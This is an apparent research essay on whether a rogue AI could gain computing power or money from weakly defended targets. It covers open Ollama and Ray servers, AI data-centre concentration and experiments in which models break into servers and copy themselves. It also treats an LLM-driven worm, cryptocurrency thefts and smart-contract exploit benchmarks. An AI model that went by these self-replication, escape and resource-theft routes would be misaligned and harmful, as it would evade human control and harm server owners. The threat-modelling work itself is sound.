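Even so, personalising every spam email would not pay. Herley calculated that in the $2,800 campaign, personalisation that multiplied the responses by 4.5 would have been worth no more than $0.00002 per email. Personalising an email with AI still costs at least a hundred times that. But AI does let attackers afford to target a large group of moderately valuable victims, who previously had too little money to justify a targeted attack.

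Attackers also face fixed costs. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimates that an automated phishing system takes about 260 hours to build and becomes more profitable than human experts at around 5,000 targets. A rogue AI that could write the system itself would save most of those hours, so it would break even with fewer targets.

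*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as ending the choice attackers used to face between studying one valuable victim closely and studying millions superficially. Attackers also concentrated on popular software, because finding a flaw takes much the same work whether a program has a thousand users or a million. If AI can find flaws with little effort, obscure programs that hardly anyone has checked become worth attacking too.

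To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 cases, of which 19 were real and three were serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, which was still too much for attacks on so few users to be profitable. The researchers also had to confirm the flaws by hand, because the model could not build working attacks. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models have largely overcome that limitation.

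AI can also help attackers after a break-in. In a collection of half a million emails from the energy company Enron, AI models found about twice as many passwords as a standard search tool. The models cost $60 to $100 to run and the tool cost $1.50, so a thief would profit from using the models only if the extra passwords were worth more than the difference. One model also inferred from an employee's messages that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use.

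*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) concludes that attackers with AI will try to maximise their total profit over many varied victims, and that very low success rates can be good enough. That is plausible for the parts of an attack that consist of writing and reading. AI could take over the long conversations that Herley gave as examples of work that doesn't scale, including scam correspondence and perhaps the recruitment of mules, but it would not stop a bank from reversing a transfer. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) warns against assuming that a reliable, working attack will become as cheap as the computing time needed to run the model.

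Lower costs don't necessarily move attackers towards richer victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models the effect of AI on ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment to unlock them. In the model, successful attacks increased greatly against small companies but only modestly against large ones. In a separate model of attacks on infrastructure, AI drew more attackers to large targets, although successful attacks still grew faster against small ones.

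These results are tentative. Murray and colleagues mostly used language models in place of human experts, advised against using the exact numbers for decisions, and published before Mythos Preview appeared. But the pattern fits the profit condition, because when attempts become cheaper, the first victims to become profitable are those that were already weakly defended but not quite valuable enough to attack.

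### When the AI wants computing power

Much of Herley's argument depends on the attacker wanting money. A rogue AI could also want processors to run on, in which case two of the largest costs would shrink.

First, attackers can often find valuable computers by searching for them. A person's bank balance is private, but some software for hosting language models sends a list of the installed models to anyone who connects, and the control panels of some computing clusters display the number and type of graphics processors. Suppose that 1 server in 10,000 has useful processors, that half of these servers show this publicly, and that only 1 in 100,000 of the others gives a misleading sign of having them. The sign is then 50,000 times as common among good targets as among other servers, which is a hundred times the ratio Herley's thief needs. These numbers are invented, but the result would hold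 even if they were wrong by a large factor. The sign doesn't show whether a server is easy to break into, but a program can test that with little effort.

The other obstacle is cashing out. Herley considered hijacked home computers nearly worthless because there were few ways to make money from them, and criminals sold them for between 10 and 18 cents each. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI that copies itself onto a stolen server with eight H100s, because it uses the server directly and needs no money mules or buyer.

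The AI would instead have the problem of keeping control of the server after breaking in. The owner of expensive processors is likely to notice when they are busy at unexpected times or when the electricity bill rises. If the AI rented computing power rather than stealing it, it would need money, and Herley's whole argument would apply again.

Defenders can also make good targets harder to find. Herley suggested creating phantom targets, such as bank accounts that exist only to waste thieves' time. Because good targets are rare, even a modest number of convincing fakes can greatly reduce the share of attempts that succeed. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes a decoy for attackers who use AI. It keeps a record of each intruder and shows them the same false network on every visit, including any changes they made earlier. This decoy cost defenders about 63 percent less per session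 than one run entirely by a language model, but the researchers have not yet measured how much it costs an attacker.

Decoys may work less well for computing power than for bank accounts. A fake server can be configured to report that it has eight H100s, but it can't run calculations at their full speed without them. A rogue AI could detect the fake with a short test, but by then it would have shown the defenders how it breaks in.

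### Rivals and defenders

If good targets are easy for a rogue AI to find, they are easy for criminals to find too. Florêncio and Herley show that this competition makes the easiest victims surprisingly unattractive. A method that always works on a certain victim works for every attacker who tries it, so if 100 attackers do, each can expect a hundredth of the gain. The expected gain is the same if the first attacker to get in locks the others out. They cite a study in which about 72 percent of the computers infected with one malicious program had at least one other infection.

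The same is true of processors. If a criminal is already using a stolen server to mine cryptocurrency, a rogue AI has to share it or evict the criminal, and the slowdown from two intruders is more likely to alert the owner. A company that loses a lot of money through a simple mistake also usually corrects it, so targets that are both weakly defended and rich shouldn't stay that way for long.

New weak targets keep appearing, though, whenever somebody connects a badly configured server to the internet. An AI that scans continuously could reach some of them before anyone else. How many it got would depend on its advantage over its rivals. A copy of a public open-weight model would be competing with criminals who run the same model, with no obvious advantage over them. A stolen copy of a laboratory's best unreleased model might find flaws that nobody else could, and for a while it would be the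 only attacker able to exploit them.

Defenders use AI as well. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as highly severe. Mozilla has staff who can repair such flaws, but the people behind little-used software often don't. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the Chrome extensions, only one developer replied. Defensive AI will therefore probably help well-run organisations first. This should strengthen the link between a target's value and how hard it is to attack, except where a rich organisation depends on neglected software.

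### An intruder who moved on to softer networks

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker who behaved much as Herley would predict. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. These devices are firewalls, which control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The intruder had limited skills but used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools.

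The intruder got into the firewalls without needing to find a flaw in them. A program scanned the internet for devices with publicly accessible login pages, then tried common passwords on those protected only by a password. The settings stored on each firewall contained more passwords and a map of the network behind it. Tools written with AI sorted this information, explored the network and produced a ranked list of machines to attack. In several organisations the intruder copied the complete database of staff passwords. The intruder also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before demanding a ransom.

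AWS reports that the intruder gave up on well-defended networks and moved on to softer ones. The researchers could follow this closely because the intruder had left plans and notes on a public server. In the notes, the intruder recorded repeated failures against software that the owners had updated and connections they had closed. The intruder concluded that one victim's most important systems were well protected and offered no way in.

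The intruder may have had no choice but to move on. AWS found that he or she couldn't adapt when the AI's plan failed, or repair an attack that didn't work. Moving on also made economic sense, since the next network took almost no effort to try. With a model as good as GPT-6 Astra, the intruder might have broken into some of the abandoned networks on the first attempt. An attacker who wants profit would still start with the weakest networks, but could easily break into many more.

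The intruder also chose targets that were easy to attack, regardless of industry, and still got deep into organisations that probably had a lot to lose. AWS does not report any earnings by the intruder, so it is unclear whether the campaign would have paid for the hardware a rogue AI needs. The firewalls themselves could not have run a large model.

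## Weakly defended computers and what they can run

A rogue AI needs machines that are as badly protected as those firewalls but have enough graphics memory to run it. Many people now connect suitable machines to the internet to run AI models, and some leave them open to anyone. Security companies have counted the open machines that run two popular programs, Ollama and Ray. These counts are the best available evidence of how much computing power weakly defended targets hold.

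### Open Ollama servers

Ollama is a free program for downloading language models and running them on one's own hardware. By default, it accepts requests only from the machine it is on. An owner can change one setting to use it from elsewhere, but Ollama doesn't ask for a password, so unless the owner adds some protection, anyone on the internet can then question the models, delete them or load new ones. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) points out that several cloud companies offer the program as a ready-made package, so people can set up a server without knowing much about security.

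These servers present almost no difficulty. A rogue AI could send them questions without breaking in, and their owners would pay for the electricity. But it would not fully control the computers, so the program that carries out its actions would have to run elsewhere.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to find open Ollama servers. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries.

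Most of these hosts appeared only intermittently. The researchers saw 36 percent of them just once, while 13 percent, or about 23,000, appeared more than 100 times each and made up nearly 76 percent of the sightings. A laptop that is online for one evening is of little use to an AI that needs to keep running, so the 23,000 persistent hosts matter much more than the total.

SentinelLABS identifies about 5,000 hosts as both capable and dependable. On average, they were available 87 percent of the time and ran 1.8 models. "Capable" mainly means that the models could use tools, for example to run code or look things up in other systems. It does not describe the hardware, which the researchers did not examine directly.

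The models give some idea of the hardware, and most were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26 percent of hosts, and smaller models were nearly as common. Owners had usually compressed them, and 4-bit formats made up 72 percent of the total. An ordinary gaming card can run a model with 14 billion parameters, which takes up 7 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, but Kimi K3 takes up 200 times as much.

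The size of the model a server is running shows only the minimum power of the machine, though. Someone with an H100 may well use it to try out an 8-billion-parameter model, and from outside that server looks much like a home computer. Some open Ollama servers are therefore probably far more powerful than they appear. An AI could test this by trying to run a larger model, but the owner might notice.

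Many of the hosts could also help a rogue AI hide. By one of SentinelLABS's classifications, 56 percent were on networks that mainly connect homes and small businesses. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 percent of the hosts, depending on the method. Websites tend to trust traffic from home and small-business networks because it usually comes from people. A cloud company can also switch off a misused server in its data centre, but nobody has similar control over a computer in someone's home.

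### Competition for the open servers

Criminals already use these machines. On 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers and found 7,675. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that 4,209 of them, or 54.8 percent, showed signs that outsiders had accessed them. On 1,817 servers, for example, somebody had loaded a model from a numerical address rather than a named website. These signs don't show how much the visitors used the servers, and some visitors may only have been testing whether a server was open.

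*Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a criminal group that searched for open AI servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. By October 2026, attackers had automated more of the work with an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*).

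The resale business matters to the cost of cashing out because a computer that can run a language model, unlike the hijacked home computers Herley dismissed, produces something people will pay for. A rogue AI could sell access too, but it would compete with sellers who got their servers for nothing, and the low prices suggest that one small model on one gaming card earns very little.

### Ray clusters and their A100s

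Ray is a free program that divides AI work among a cluster of linked computers. Its developers designed it for closed networks and left the control interface without a login because they assumed owners would keep strangers out by other means. Many owners don't, and anyone who can reach an open cluster's interface can give the cluster work.

In November 2025 the security company Oligo found that criminals were doing this on several continents. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes how the criminals took over clusters to mine cryptocurrency and looked in particular for Nvidia A100s. The A100 is one generation older than the H100 and does roughly a third as many calculations per second, but its larger version has the same 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting one from a cloud company cost $3 to $4 an hour, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz.

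The criminals also selected machines by size. Their software at one stage looked for machines with at least four processor cores, and later for at least eight. Checking was easy because a cluster's own software lists its processors. One of the clusters had a terabyte of ordinary memory. Ray passes work to every machine in a cluster, so a single open interface was enough to use them all.

An open Ray cluster takes about as little skill to enter as an open Ollama server, yet it can hold hundreds of times as much computing power. This is direct evidence against the claim that soft targets always hold few resources. Such exceptions can arise because a start-up or university group may rent expensive chips for an urgent project without making anyone responsible for security. Ray's developers also regard the missing login as a design choice, so there is no corrected version for owners to install.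 And stolen computing time does an owner much less obvious harm than stolen money, so owners have less reason to protect a valuable cluster.

The criminals got only part of the value of what they took. They used only about 60 percent of a cluster's processors and concealed their use of its graphics chips, so that the owners would be less likely to notice. Several gangs fought over the same clusters and shut down each other's mining programs. Florêncio and Herley predicted this competition, and a rogue AI would have to join it. A copy of a model would also be harder to conceal than a mining program if it needed most of a chip's memory, because the owner's work would start to fail.

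Defenders found it hard to end the campaign. GitLab, a website for sharing code, removed the criminals' account on 5 November, and five days later they were active on GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub took down their pages on 17 November, they created new ones the same day. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the operation may have begun in September 2024, more than a year before they noticed it. Oligo sells protection against attacks like these, so it has an interest in making them look serious, but the criminals' methods are well documented. The report doesn't give the number of A100s the criminals controlled, so we can't compare their gains with what a rogue AI would need.

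### What the counts leave out

Lumelsky and Elbaz found more than 200,000 open Ray servers, compared with a few thousand when Oligo first reported the problem in March 2024. Such totals are a poor guide to computing power, and those for Ollama differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the researchers counted.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
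| SentinelLABS | Every host seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| SentinelLABS | Hosts seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 |
| Censys | Hosts identified with high confidence | About 10,600 |
| Cornelißen, on Rapid7's scan | Open hosts on 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

The Censys figure comes from an earlier investigation, *Ollama Drama*. *Ollama Drama* also found that more than a quarter of the servers did not use the program's standard port, the numbered channel on which a program receives messages. A scan that checks only the standard port will miss these servers, so the number of open servers on a given day may be higher than the smaller totals, but it is probably much closer to them than to 175,108.

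Duplicates could account for part of the difference. Many internet providers change their home customers' addresses from time to time, and a scanner that recognises computers by address will count the same one again. That might explain many of the roughly 63,000 hosts that SentinelLABS saw only once. A scan can also undercount, since one Ray interface may provide access to a hundred machines.

Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to look like open machines and record what intruders do. Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that their total includes some honeypots but don't estimate how many, and SentinelLABS does not discuss them. Honeypots may be especially common among the most attractive targets, because a researcher who wants to study thieves has good reason to advertise expensive chips.

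The largest gap in the scan data is hardware. An open server could be a ten-year-old desktop or a rack of H100s, but both are counted the same. A handful of large clusters could easily have more computing power than all the open laptops together, so any estimate of the total depends mostly on machines that can't be distinguished from the rest in the scans.

These scans also count only machines that can be used without breaking in. They leave out company servers running outdated software and gaming computers whose owners open malicious attachments. A model with slightly more skill could break into those too.

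### Where most of the computing power is

Most AI chips are in very large buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies build them. Its *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that 86 sites held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Epoch AI has since extended its list to 99 sites. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI and has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s. OpenAI's main site in Abilene, Texas, comes next with 1.019 million, and three other sites on the list have between 769,000 and 818,000 each. Together these five have about 4.9 million H100 equivalents. Even if each of the 5,000 dependable Ollama hosts had a whole H100, Colossus 2 would have almost 300 times their combined computing power.

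Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for computing power at a single site rose from about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling every seven months by Epoch AI's calculation.

These figures support the second step of the argument against weakest-target thresholds. If the firms that own most of the chips protect them well, a model that can take over only weakly defended computers cannot use most of the world's computing power. An AI that needed as much computing power as a leading laboratory could not get it from open servers.

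The concentration matters much less for an AI that needs fewer chips. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI puts the world total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. The 5,000 in the earlier worked example are about 0.025 percent of that, and the eighteen H100s that can hold Kimi K3 are less than a millionth. Even if the large sites held 99 percent of all AI chips, the other 1 percent would still contain 202,000 H100-equivalents. No one has measured how well owners protect the few hundredths of a percent that are easiest to take over.

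Chips in well-guarded buildings can be poorly protected too. Cloud companies rent out much of their hardware, and a customer can leave a rented server open just as easily as someone with a computer at home. SentinelLABS found 32 percent of the Ollama hosts in its study on the networks of the largest cloud companies. Of the hosts in the United States, 18 percent were in Virginia, which has an unusually large number of cloud data centres. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found many of the open Ray servers in cloud systems.

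An intruder who takes over a customer's server gets only the computing power that customer rents. The cloud company can cut the server off within minutes, and if the intruder rents more, the customer will see an unexpectedly high bill. A weakly defended customer in a secure data centre therefore exposes only a small share of the site's computing power, though that share may still be large compared with what a rogue AI needs to survive.

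### Experiments on self-replication

Open servers would help a rogue AI only if it could take one over, install a model and keep it running. Researchers at first tested these skills separately. In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of a company, installing a model on new hardware and keeping it running there, but no model had to carry out the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model AISI tried, had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it could try each task ten times.

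Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, combined the steps in one test in May 2026. Its researchers gave an agent the address of a server with a deliberate flaw in its website. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain the server's password, copy a model onto the server and start the model running. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights private. These models instead installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up about 119 gigabytes. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

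| Model | Release | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 16 | 33% |

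These rates exclude runs in which the model refused to take part. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in 4 of 40 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Refusals would offer little protection against an AI that had already gone rogue, or against people who retrain an open-weight model not to refuse.

Breaking in was often easier than installing a working copy of the model. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs but produced a working copy in only six, usually because it failed while transferring the model or starting it up. Opus 4.6 gained control about as often and was much better at installing the model. On servers this weakly defended, most of the progress between November 2025 and February 2026 was therefore in ordinary system administration, which a threshold based only on the skill needed to break in would have missed.

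The researchers also tested whether a copy could go on to make another. They rented four servers from several companies, one each in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, all with a suitable graphics chip. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian server with a single instruction. It broke into the American server and installed itself there. The new copy did the same to the server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to the one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

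That was one successful chain, so its speed is better evidence of what is possible than of what usually happens. In separate tests on three successive servers, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19, 9 and 6 percent of runs. With only one attempt at each server, it would complete all three about once in a thousand tries.

A real agent could keep trying, though. A population of copies grows if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before somebody removes it. The researchers found that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in 10 days and produce about 14 new copies, even with a success rate of 6 percent. If owners removed copies after 12 hours, each copy would produce only about 0.7 new copies at that rate, and the population would die out.

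This calculation assumes that each copy always has another suitable machine to attack. The researchers expect finding such machines to be the main difficulty outside the laboratory. In their tests, they gave the agents the target's address, and every target already had the right kind of chips. A real agent would have to find machines it could reach that had both a flaw it could use and enough graphics memory, and only a small share of the servers on the internet have enough graphics memory.

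The Ray campaign suggests that this obstacle is smaller than it looks. Criminals with no unusual skill found clusters of A100s on several continents, and a single 80-gigabyte A100 is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B. They had an advantage over the agents in the experiment because they were looking for one well-known mistake and could scan for it automatically. An AI could do the same, but it would then be limited to computers whose owners had made that mistake, and it would share them with criminals who also knew about it.

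The experiment's servers were also easier to break into than most real ones. They had no layers of defence, and each kept its own login details where an intruder could read them, which the researchers acknowledge is rare in practice. But AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra show that the best models can now get through much better defences. A more skilled model can break into more machines, but its skill doesn't change how much memory those machines have.

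### A worm that borrows computing power

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The most damaging past worms, such as WannaCry in 2017, relied on a fixed set of flaws, so owners could block them by patching those flaws. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a different attack for each machine it encounters.

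The researchers built an isolated, simulated company network of 33 machines, with servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras and sensors. They released the worm on it 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and spread to 20.4, or 61.8 percent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

The worm used an open-weight model from 2025, small enough to fit on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. In 954 attempts, it identified the right flaw 82 percent of the time but took control in only 44 percent of those cases. The rest usually failed because its code contained mistakes. The worm still did well overall because other copies tried again when one failed. When the researchers gave it access to published descriptions of flaws that became public after the model's training, it could use those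 too, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws.

Only five of the 33 machines were supposed to have graphics chips. On the other 28, the worm installed a small program that sent queries to a model running elsewhere and carried out its responses. A camera that could never run a language model can therefore still help a rogue AI by searching the network around it and passing on what it finds. This makes cheap, weakly defended machines more useful than their computing power suggests, though mainly as a way into other systems.

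Borrowing adds no computing power, however, so every camera that joins sends more requests to the same few graphics chips, and the worm slows down unless it captures more. In the main experiment, Guan and colleagues avoided this limit by running the model on their own shared pool of 30 chips, which stayed available whatever the worm did. They acknowledge that this may have made the worm spread faster than one starting with a single chip. In a separate test on machines with real graphics chips, the worm installed its model and launched a new copy in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts. Both parts of the process therefore work, but neither test showed a worm running for a week on captured hardware alone.

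The researchers say each new infection costs nothing, because the victims pay for the computing. That is true for a criminal who starts the worm and walks away. But a rogue AI would give up computing time, because it could have used the same chips for something else.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of that cost. Thirty chips served 15 runs at once, or two chips per run. If the chips were busy for the whole week, each run used 336 chip-hours, or about 16 for each machine the worm spread to. Palisade gives the price of an A100 as $1 to $2 an hour, so the cost would be roughly $16 to $32 per machine.

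Most of those machines gave the worm no computing power. If it captured the five with graphics chips at the average rate, it gained about three of them per run and used around 110 chip-hours for each. A captured chip would have to run for four and a half days to make up for that. In an office where 1 machine in 1,000 had a suitable chip, the worm would use more than 16,000 chip-hours to find one, which is nearly two years of work for a single chip.

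An AI that spread to every computer it could reach would therefore usually lose computing power. It would do better to check first whether a machine has the right chips, as the criminals did with Ray clusters, and attack only the machines that have them. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia sold 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years, and that most of them have enough memory for the worm's model. However, most of these chips are inside large sites, and the worm has not been tested against defences like theirs.

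The researchers planted at least one flaw in each of the 33 machines, and every machine could connect to all the others. None ran software to detect intruders. Most real networks mix weak machines with well-protected ones and isolate some from the rest, so a worm would reach fewer machines and more of its attempts would fail.

The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network because it had to query the model hundreds of times for each target. WannaCry spread to hundreds of thousands of computers within days. Five days is still less than the 10 that companies typically take to notice an intruder, and faster chips and better models will shorten the worm's time further. But a company that watched its network closely would have time to respond, especially since the researchers had given the worm no means of hiding.

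## Cryptocurrency exchanges, wallets and smart contracts

A rogue AI that can't capture enough graphics chips could steal money to rent them. Cryptocurrency is a likely target. Anyone with the secret key to a wallet can spend its contents, and no bank can reverse the payment, so theft isn't limited by the need for money mules, as it was with bank accounts. But if careless holders of cryptocurrency own little of it, an AI that can rob only them won't be able to rent many chips.

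### Busy exchanges and break-ins

Exchanges swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money and usually hold coins for their customers. For *Beware the Middleman* (2013), Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin collected the trading records of 40 Bitcoin exchanges up to January 2013 and searched online forums for reports of thefts and closures. Eighteen of the exchanges had closed, and hackers or other criminals had breached nine.

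To see whether bigger exchanges suffered more breaches, Moore and Christin fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of an event changes with other quantities. For an exchange that trades V bitcoins a day and has been open for m months, the chance p of a breach is given by

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −4.304 + 0.514 × log₂V − 0.104 × m

Each doubling of an exchange's trading volume multiplies the odds of a breach by about 1.67. After a year in business, an exchange that trades 275 bitcoins a day has a 20 percent chance of a breach, and one that trades 5,570 has a 70 percent chance. The raw counts show the same pattern, since criminals had breached four of the five busiest exchanges but only five of the other 35.

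Unlike breaches, closures were less common at exchanges with more trade. Each doubling of trade reduced the rate of closure by 16 percent. Of the 18 exchanges that closed, 13 had not reported a breach.

These results count against the claim that valuable targets are harder to attack, but they don't refute it, because the data include only successful thefts. A large exchange that stops 99 of its 100 attackers will still suffer more breaches than a small one that nobody tries to rob. The large exchanges may have been better protected, but not by enough to offset the extra attempts. A rogue AI's chances depend on how good the protection was, which a count of breaches doesn't measure.

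The finding also became weaker with more data. Moore, Christin and Szurdi (2016), in *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure*, extended the sample to 80 exchanges and the period to March 2015. Of these exchanges, 38 had closed and 25 had suffered a breach. This time they compared the data by quarter, and found no significant correlation between an exchange's trading volume in a quarter and whether it was breached in that quarter. They had also changed the definition of a breach to include accidental loss of data and theft by an exchange's own operators. One of the five busiest exchanges in the first study no longer counted as breached, because it had lost money when PayPal froze its accounts.

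Moore and colleagues also found that busier exchanges were only slightly more likely to offer two-factor authentication, which requires customers to give a second proof of identity when they log in. In 15 of the 20 breaches with usable records, the exchange already offered it at the time. Two-factor authentication is a poor measure of how well an exchange is defended, since it mainly protects customers' accounts and not the exchange's own keys. But neither study provides evidence that rich exchanges were much better defended than poor ones in Bitcoin's early years.

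A breach often led a weak exchange to close. In the follow-up, the odds of closing were 13 times higher in a quarter with a breach. The effect may have faded since then. Mukherjee and Moore's *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* examined 822 exchanges up to 2022 and found only a weak link between breaches and closure. Some exchanges recover and hold plenty of money again without becoming much safer. Mt. Gox, once the largest exchange, suffered two breaches.

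### A few thefts make up most of the losses

Cash.Online's *Kryptodiebstahl erreicht 3,4 Milliarden Dollar* reports that thieves took $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. Only 2022 had a higher total. Nearly $1.5 billion of that came from one exchange, Bybit.

The total for 2026 is already far higher because of one theft. On the night of 30 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026) describes it as the biggest cryptocurrency theft on record. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Frances, 2026) puts losses for the year up to 31 October at $8.74 billion.

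| | 2025 | 2026, to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Total stolen | $2.72 billion | $8.74 billion |
| Largest theft | $1.4 billion (Bybit) | $6.36 billion (Binance) |
| Five largest thefts together | $1.94 billion | $7.66 billion |
| Share taken by the five largest | 71% | 88% |

These figures come from the tracker DefiLlama. CertiK, another tracker, reports higher totals for both years, $3.35 billion and $9.2 billion, and Chainalysis's figure for 2025 is also higher. The trackers don't all count the same things, but the concentration is so strong that it hardly depends on which tracker is used. The roughly 320 smaller thefts of 2026 averaged about $3.4 million.

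Very capable thieves took most of the money. State-backed groups took $2.02 billion, about 60 percent of Chainalysis's total for 2025. The analysis company TRM Labs attributes the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. According to CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026*, the security company Blockaid linked 55 percent of that period's losses to the same group. If the richest targets were also the easiest to rob, amateurs would have robbed more of them before North Korean hackers did.

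The methods also differed with the size of the theft. Blockaid counted 212 incidents in the first half of 2026, and attackers exploited mistakes in code in nearly four-fifths of them. But about three-quarters of the money went to thieves who misused keys with special privileges. Protos' *Crypto hackers snatch over $1B in 68 incidents this year* (2026) explains that wealthy projects have improved their code, so thieves seeking large sums now deceive employees and take over their machines. Binance's preliminary investigation suggests that its attacker started from an engineer's laptop. The laptop did not hold much money itself, so it is an example of reachable value rather than of a soft target that holds a lot of money.

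Excluding the Binance theft, losses in the first ten months of 2026 were about 5 percent lower than a year earlier, although incidents rose from 120 to 325. The average loss per incident fell from about $21 million to $7 million. Many people in the industry suspect that AI has made small and old contracts easier to attack. That would fit Murray and colleagues' model, in which cheaper attacks mostly add poorer victims. Protos cautions that AI also helps researchers notice thefts they would once have missed.

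### What AI agents found in smart contracts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, the public record of a cryptocurrency's transactions. It holds cryptocurrency and pays it out according to fixed rules. Anyone can send it instructions, so a thief who finds a mistake in the rules may be able to empty it without getting past a login.

In December 2025 Anthropic published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 smart contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. In each test, an agent gets a private copy of the blockchain as it was just before the theft and has an hour to write a profitable attack. Anthropic measured the results in dollars.

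Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550 million in simulated money. The models may have read about many of these thefts during training, so Anthropic looked separately at the 34 contracts that thieves had exploited after 1 March 2025, which most of the models could not have read about. The models exploited 19 of these, taking up to $4.6 million in simulated money.

Anthropic also checked whether attacks on more complicated contracts brought in more money and found no meaningful correlation. The amount taken depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. This is evidence against a close link between a target's value and its difficulty, but it is weaker than it seems because the set contains only contracts that somebody had already robbed, which leaves out valuable ones that withstood every attack.

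The test on live contracts is more useful for judging what an AI could earn. Anthropic selected 2,849 recently created contracts that had no known flaws and at least $1,000 within reach, and ran the attacks on a simulated copy of the blockchain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract.

The profit was therefore $218, or less than 8 cents per contract examined. Cheaper models would raise the profit, and Anthropic reported that the number of tokens its models needed for a successful attack had fallen by about 70 percent over four generations. But even if GPT-5 had cost nothing, the AI would have earned only $3,694. To earn much more, it would have to find flaws that GPT-5 missed or attack contracts that hold more. It would also have to compete with other thieves. Four days after the agents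 found one of the flaws, a real thief discovered it independently and took about $1,000.

Models have become much better at this since then. In February 2026 OpenAI and the investment company Paradigm published EVMbench, a test based on 120 flaws, most of them from professional reviews of contracts. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in more than 70 percent of the attack tasks, compared with about 32 percent for GPT-5, which was six months older. EVMbench measures skill rather than earnings, so it can't be used to estimate how much money a newer model would find in live contracts.

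Together, these tests support the view that most weakly defended contracts hold little money, with a few exceptions that hold millions. The largest known exception in cryptocurrency was not a contract.

### The LuBian fortune

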